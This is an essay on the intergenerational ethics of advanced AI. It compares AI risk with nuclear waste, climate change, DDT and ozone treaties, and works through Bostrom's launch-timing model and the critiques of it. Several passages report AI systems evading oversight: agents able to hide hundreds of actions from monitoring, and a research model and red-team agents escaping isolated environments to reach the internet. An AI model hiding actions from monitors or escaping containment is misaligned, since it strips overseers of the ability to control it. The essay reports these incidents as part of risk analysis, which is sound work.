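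The rule does apply if people survive but have to supervise dangerous AI systems indefinitely. They would need to monitor the systems, protect the weights from theft and defend against misuse of published models. Radioactive waste gets easier to guard as it decays, and the guards can eventually bury it, but software doesn't decay and nobody has invented an equivalent of deep burial for it.

The supervised systems might also evade their supervisors. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, described flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the repairs.

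Not all of this work would be an undue burden. If people in 2100 still use AI to run hospitals and design medicines, it is fair for them to pay for supervising it, just as today's airline passengers pay for air traffic control. It becomes unfair if they can't stop paying, for example because copies of a dangerous system have spread beyond anyone's control, or because banks and power grids rely on it so heavily that switching it off would do enormous damage.

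Indefinite supervision will also eventually fail unless the danger shrinks. *False Twins*, a summary of an article in the journal *Global Policy*, argues that if each generation passes responsibility for nuclear weapons to the next without working towards disarmament, the risk accumulates and nuclear war is never ruled out.

Suppose the people supervising AI have a 1% chance each year of a disastrous failure. The chance of at least one is 63% over a century and almost 100% over 1,000 years. If researchers instead halve the yearly risk every decade, the chance of a disastrous failure ever happening is about 18%. Rolling stewardship of AI is therefore defensible only if each generation makes the next one's job easier.

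Finland also made the users of nuclear power pay for waste disposal in advance. No similar fund appears to exist for supervising AI. According to Diario TI, Amodei thinks regulation shouldn't exempt AI companies from liability for damage. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and only against a company that still exists.

### Would there be any warning?

Greenhouse gases and persistent chemicals build up over decades. Scientists can measure them in the air or in breast milk, governments can tighten the rules when the readings get worse, and halving emissions prevents part of the harm. Druzin and colleagues think AI is different because we may not be able to correct a mistake once a hostile system is out of control.

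In their *Editorial* for issue 2/2022 of the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, Tremmel, Clover and Rutsche compare climate change to a ship heading for a cliff in fog, where the crew know what a crash would do but not when it will come. They compare AI to sailing into the Bermuda Triangle, where other ships are said to have vanished and nobody knows why. Climate tipping points make the two risks more alike. Scientists have identified about fifteen, they note, and past one of these the Greenland ice sheet would keep melting even if temperatures returned to their pre-industrial level. We can tell from rising temperatures that a threshold is getting closer, but not how close it is.

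Nuclear deterrence may be a better comparison with AI than climate change or pollution. *False Twins* contrasts the damage from climate change, which people can increasingly see, with nuclear risk, which can suddenly turn into a catastrophe and whose future victims seem remote. A long peace is weak evidence that deterrence is safe. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 45%. Several years without an AI catastrophe would be even weaker evidence of safety, since developers keep replacing the systems with more capable ones.

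There have been some warnings, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, which were the July attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation, and OpenAI is his main competitor, though he admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents. We can still only guess how far such incidents are from threatening human life.

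If a catastrophe could be sudden, rules that adjust to damage as it appears are a poor model for AI. A government can raise its carbon price when estimates of harm go up, but it can't tighten its AI rules after human extinction. The chemical treaty's practice of screening new substances before they reach the market is a better model. Climate lawsuits are harder to copy, because the young Germans who won in 2021 could point to a carbon budget that would run out around 2031, and AI has no such budget or date.

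### What the pauses of 2026 showed about competition

Finland's regulator spent more than four and a half years on the application to operate the Onkalo repository, and no other country gained an advantage during that time. AI companies, by contrast, measure their delays in days or weeks.

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

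Anthropic followed on 30 November by postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

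*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. He thought the leading Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead.

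But Anthropic's six-week delay is short compared with what Amodei thinks safety research needs. In his September essay he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 many researchers called for a six-month pause, but no company paused. Amodei considered that proposal premature because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

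Competition also seems to affect the other limits Anthropic has set itself. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors, which is plausible for a company that had sold shares to the public earlier that month. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and says it may extend the wait.

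The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by combining good safety practices with commercial success. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. His criticism is persuasive if the danger is as large as Anthropic's staff have suggested. But if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would still be racing, and one fewer company would be pressing for rules.

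OpenAI also doesn't know what others will do. NDTV Profit reported that the company had paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal assigns nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for cheating, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures.

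### Could a treaty like the Montreal Protocol work?

Governments have overcome this kind of competition before. The agreement to phase out ozone-destroying gases succeeded under conditions that exist only partly for AI.

| What helped the Montreal Protocol | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Substitutes that did the same job | Partly: narrower systems could provide some of the benefits |
| A leading producer that backed controls | Yes: OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for common limits |
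| A ban on trade with countries that stayed out | Not yet, though advanced chips could serve the purpose |
| Banned gases that scientists could detect in the air | No: training takes place inside data centres |
| Damage that scientists had measured | Partly: there have been incidents but no catastrophe |

The biggest obstacle is that the most powerful AI has no full substitute. A government that limits its own may believe it is giving an economic and military advantage to a rival that doesn't.

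Limits on the sale of advanced chips could push countries to join an AI agreement, as the ozone treaty's trade ban pushed countries to join that treaty. Amodei, however, wants the United States to keep its export controls against China while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Keeping the controls may protect the American lead, but China wouldn't get the chips by signing.

Inspectors inside AI companies could make up for the lack of any airborne signal. Amodei compares them to the officials regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to work with some inspectors. But they can verify a pause only at companies that admit them, and so far access is voluntary. Amodei also warned that some agreements between American companies to slow down would raise legal problems without government support.

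The test ban of 1963 may be a closer precedent, because military rivals reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't verify from outside. The United States and China might likewise start with whatever parts of AI development they can both verify, since a system that nobody controls would threaten both of them. But they might stop there and keep racing in everything else, as the nuclear powers kept testing weapons underground.

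## Does it matter that people alive now share the danger and the benefits of AI?

Unlike the consigner in the Routleys' parable, who doesn't travel on the bus, AI developers are exposed to the risk they create. If advanced AI killed everyone in the 2030s, the people who built it would die too, along with their children. If it went well, they might be cured of diseases that would otherwise have killed them. With nuclear waste and greenhouse gases, by contrast, people alive now get the energy, and most of the harm falls on people born later.

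Later generations also have an unusual stake in AI, because they could inherit its benefits or never exist. Someone who counts only people alive now can treat developing AI as a gamble that people take with their own lives, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rejecting the more common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but without a bypass he may have just months to live. The operation could kill him today or give him many more years in better health. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually, but superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

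Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives an average remaining life of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

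(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which average years of life break even, not an estimate of the actual risk. Bostrom, replying to a critic online, denied that it shows such a risk to be acceptable. Few people would accept a 96% chance that the launch kills everyone in order to raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk about 77%, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for no extra years.

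### How long would it be worth waiting?

A patient may put off an operation if a better surgeon will soon be available. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the extinction risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it cuts the extinction risk by more than the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded.

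Let p₀ be the extinction risk today and r the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (0.025) and m₁ after it (0.0007). The best delay, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the time it takes for the risk to fall to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%, and eight months from 20%. From 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, the best choice is to launch immediately.

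Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best choice in the model is to launch at once. With progress of 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because most of the safety work is soon done.

In climate economics, a higher discount rate makes a risk easier to accept, because the damage comes late. Discounting has the opposite effect in this model, because the danger comes at launch and most of the extra years of life come centuries later. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 18.6% to 15.1%. If the risk starts at 50%, this lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. But if life after launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier date, since each year of waiting postpones the better life.

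The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for a fuller model in which later years are discounted at 3%, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and people are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lives.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
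| 1% | Launch at once | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes. His plan also has a practical weakness, since developers would have to pause just when they have the most to gain by continuing.

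Most of these delays are too short because the model uses a simplified death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.78%, because most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. With 0.78% in the undiscounted formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years.

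People alive now also have different interests because their chances of dying soon differ. Suppose again that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should want a launch once the risk is down to about 32%. A young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying this year should want to wait until the risk is about 0.3%, as long as her own chance of dying stays that low. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But poor people gain from an early launch only if the treatments reach them, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would get the benefits.

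### Objections on behalf of later generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer objections to the reckless conclusions by saying they follow from a view he was only exploring. Häggström thinks writers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late. He also points out that he cares about later generations, and that the model gives no weight to this preference even though he is one of the existing people it covers.

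Replying to similar complaints in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought its implications were still worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he had spent much of his career doing the same for the impersonal view. This is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper's conclusion calls the appropriate one without any condition. Surgery risks only the patient's life, whereas extinction would also prevent every later life.

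Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, and another critic used this to restate the bargain. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good or bad as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find killing 97% of people monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could have children.

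Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He also noted that the second deal leaves people with extremely unequal lives, which some would count against it. The point about inequality is sound, but the first reply is weaker, because a company that launched a system it expected to kill people would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

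Even a modest concern for later people makes the best launch date much later. In the undiscounted model, with a starting extinction risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive now is 9.4 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone born later, as one commenter proposed, they could wait 19.6 years. Their life expectancy would then be about 819 years, and the extinction risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 6.3%.

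Another objection in the same discussion is that the argument would have worked for any earlier generation. People in 1826 were mortal too, so the same reasoning would have justified accepting a large risk of extinction in exchange for a long life. We can be glad they never had that choice, because we might never have been born.

### What does a year's delay cost?

We can also estimate the cost of delay without assuming 1,400-year lives, by counting deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year costs 62 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so on a count of the living alone the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

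62 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.78%

or about 0.8 percentage points.

If the risk is 10%, a year of safety work would have to reduce it to about 9.2% to justify the delay. If the risk is 3%, the specialists' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the work would have to remove about a quarter of it. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is smaller than the break-even reduction, so if they are right, a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

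However, AI is very unlikely to prevent every death, because some people die in wars and accidents, and many poor people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. The break-even figure is proportional to the number of deaths AI would prevent. Counting later people changes it far more. The table shows how many percentage points a year's delay must reduce the extinction risk by to break even, using the 1.3 trillion people who would be born over the next 10,000 years at today's birth rate.

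| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Counting only the living | Counting each later life as a hundredth of a present one | Counting later lives in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (62 million) | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.0047 |
| Half (31 million) | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| A tenth (6.2 million) | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.00047 |

Even if slow medical trials mean that treatments take ten years to reach people after an AI launch, postponing the launch by a year still leads to a year's worth of preventable deaths, only ten years later. The delay causes fewer of these deaths if some of the treatments would arrive anyway, through ordinary research or less powerful AI. And if one company's pause lets a more careless rival get ahead, the delay may not reduce the extinction risk at all.

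The count gives equal weight to a death that a delay fails to prevent and a death that AI causes. Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about this. One argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patient, like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure harms nobody. A regulator who bans a proven treatment is fairly close to the gunman, but nobody has proved that superintelligence would cure anyone, and it might kill everyone. Stopping its launch is more like refusing to license a drug before the trials are finished, which also leads to deaths if the drug turns out to work.

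### Does the DDT exemption support taking the risk?

When South Africa went back to using DDT in 2000, it accepted a possible danger to some children to prevent malaria deaths. The households that faced the risk also got most of the protection. Supporters of faster AI development could say that people alive now are in the same position.

| | Spraying DDT indoors | Launching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
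| Who might be harmed | Sprayed households, including children not yet born | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |
| Whether people can reverse it | They can stop spraying, and the residue breaks down over years | They can't reverse extinction |
| Substitutes | The treaty allows DDT only where no safe, effective and affordable alternative exists locally | Medical research and narrower AI might provide some of the benefits |
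| Evidence of the benefit | Decades of use against malaria | Forecasts |

The differences in scale and reversibility are enough to rule out a direct inference from the South African spraying decision to AI. A province that sprayed for five years and then found serious harm could switch to another insecticide and treat the people affected. The South African decision was defensible partly because the harm from a mistake could be limited in this way.

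Substitutes for superintelligence are harder to judge. Several critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without it. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would change his results. He says that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. In the online discussion he added that progress in longevity research had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He may be right about the pace, but the best date for superintelligence depends so much on whether a medical breakthrough comes first that the main calculation should include its probability.

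A rule modelled on the DDT exemption would require the developer to show that no safer way of getting the benefit was available. Governments would review the permission every few years. An AI system that designs malaria drugs and that its operators can switch off might well qualify, but a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off would not, because the reviews would have no effect.

### Does sharing a danger amount to consent?

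A driver who takes a blind bend at high speed shares the danger with his passengers, but they haven't agreed to it. Likewise, AI developers' willingness to risk their own lives is no evidence that anyone else has accepted the danger. It is some evidence that the developers think AI is worth the risk, but it may not be good evidence, since a developer who thinks the risk is too high might carry on because he expects rivals to build the system anyway.

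Surgery is also permissible because the patient consents, so comparing AI development to surgery raises the question of who the patient is. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper in effect lets a planner choose the operation without consulting the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever ought to decide. He also thought that processes that aren't fully legitimate would probably settle the matter anyway. That prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't make it acceptable to impose the risk on people without their consent.

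Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which he concedes may be too strict. He would require at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would be astonished to be asked. He cites no survey, and a healthy student could well answer differently from someone dying of cancer.

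A survey could test his guess, but only if it told people how likely they were to die, how likely they were to live longer and whether the treatment would reach people like them. Nobody can confidently estimate the chance of death. Changing the wording of the question doubled AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, so the results of a public poll might depend more on its wording than on what people want.

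Even a well-informed majority couldn't consent on behalf of the minority, just as a surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses because everyone else on the ward has agreed. A majority can, however, authorise a risk politically, as voters do when their government licenses an airport. Hansson's test for such risks is whether they belong to an equitable system that works to the advantage of each person exposed. AI could in principle pass this test among people alive now, but the system would have to give a farmer in Malawi a real prospect of receiving the cures AI might bring, because she faces the same chance of extinction as an AI executive in San Francisco. Future generations would have no vote, although the decision would affect their lives or prevent them from being born.

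### What existing policy shows about concern for later people

In a comment on the online version of Bostrom's paper, a critic argued that governments plainly do consider people who are not yet born, since they plan climate policy decades ahead and expect to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He thought policy often concentrates on the short term because the distant future is hard to predict. Extinction is an exception, because it would predictably leave a country with no later generations.

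Bostrom answered that governments don't follow any one moral view consistently, but act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they are neutral between everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for their present citizens. He suspected they might even leave later generations worse off on balance, because they borrow so heavily to pay for present consumption. The critic accepted that governments don't value later people equally, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity died out.

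The rules for nuclear waste support the critic more strongly than he realised. The EPA's 1985 standard gave deaths equal weight whenever they occurred over 10,000 years, and the limits for Yucca Mountain apply for a million years. But acting on this concern cost fairly little, at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and the United States still has no repository for its spent fuel. Regulators also typically issue only a 30-year permit for solid chemical waste that stays poisonous for ever.

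Climate policy fits Bostrom's description better. Governments promised in 1992 to protect the climate for future generations, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds. The American government put a high price on the damage under one president and almost stopped pricing it under the next. The science hadn't become less certain in between, so difficulty in predicting the future can't explain that change.

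Spending is a poor measure of concern, though. Finland's repository cost around €1 billion to build, far less than a rich country spends on pensions in a year, but the Finns didn't need to spend more to isolate their spent fuel. Public debt is also ambiguous, since later generations inherit the government bonds as well as the duty to repay them, along with any railways and schools the borrowing paid for.

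Another participant sided with Bostrom, arguing that people's ordinary behaviour shows little concern for posterity, since they are having fewer children. This is weak evidence, because a couple can want only one child and still want humanity to continue. The participant also cited more direct evidence, a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked in the simplest way, respondents didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad, which suggests that many people don't, at least at first, share Parfit's judgement about the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone.

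Policies on waste and climate can't show what governments think about extinction, because they protect people whom everyone expects to be born. A radiation dose limit is meant to protect a resident of Amargosa Valley from cancer in the year 12,000, but it doesn't make the valley more likely to have residents then. The limit conflicts with Bostrom's assumption that only people alive now count, but a government could apply it strictly without having a view on whether humanity should continue.

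The critic tried to fill this gap by imagining that everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. That is very plausible, although Scheffler's argument suggests that they would do so partly because the people still alive would despair.

Present policy therefore gives later people some weight, but much less than it gives voters. Even a small weight matters for AI. If AI would save all 62 million people who die each year, and only people alive now count, delaying it by a year must reduce the extinction risk by 0.78 percentage points to be justified. Counting each later life as a hundredth of a present one lowers the required reduction to 0.30 points.
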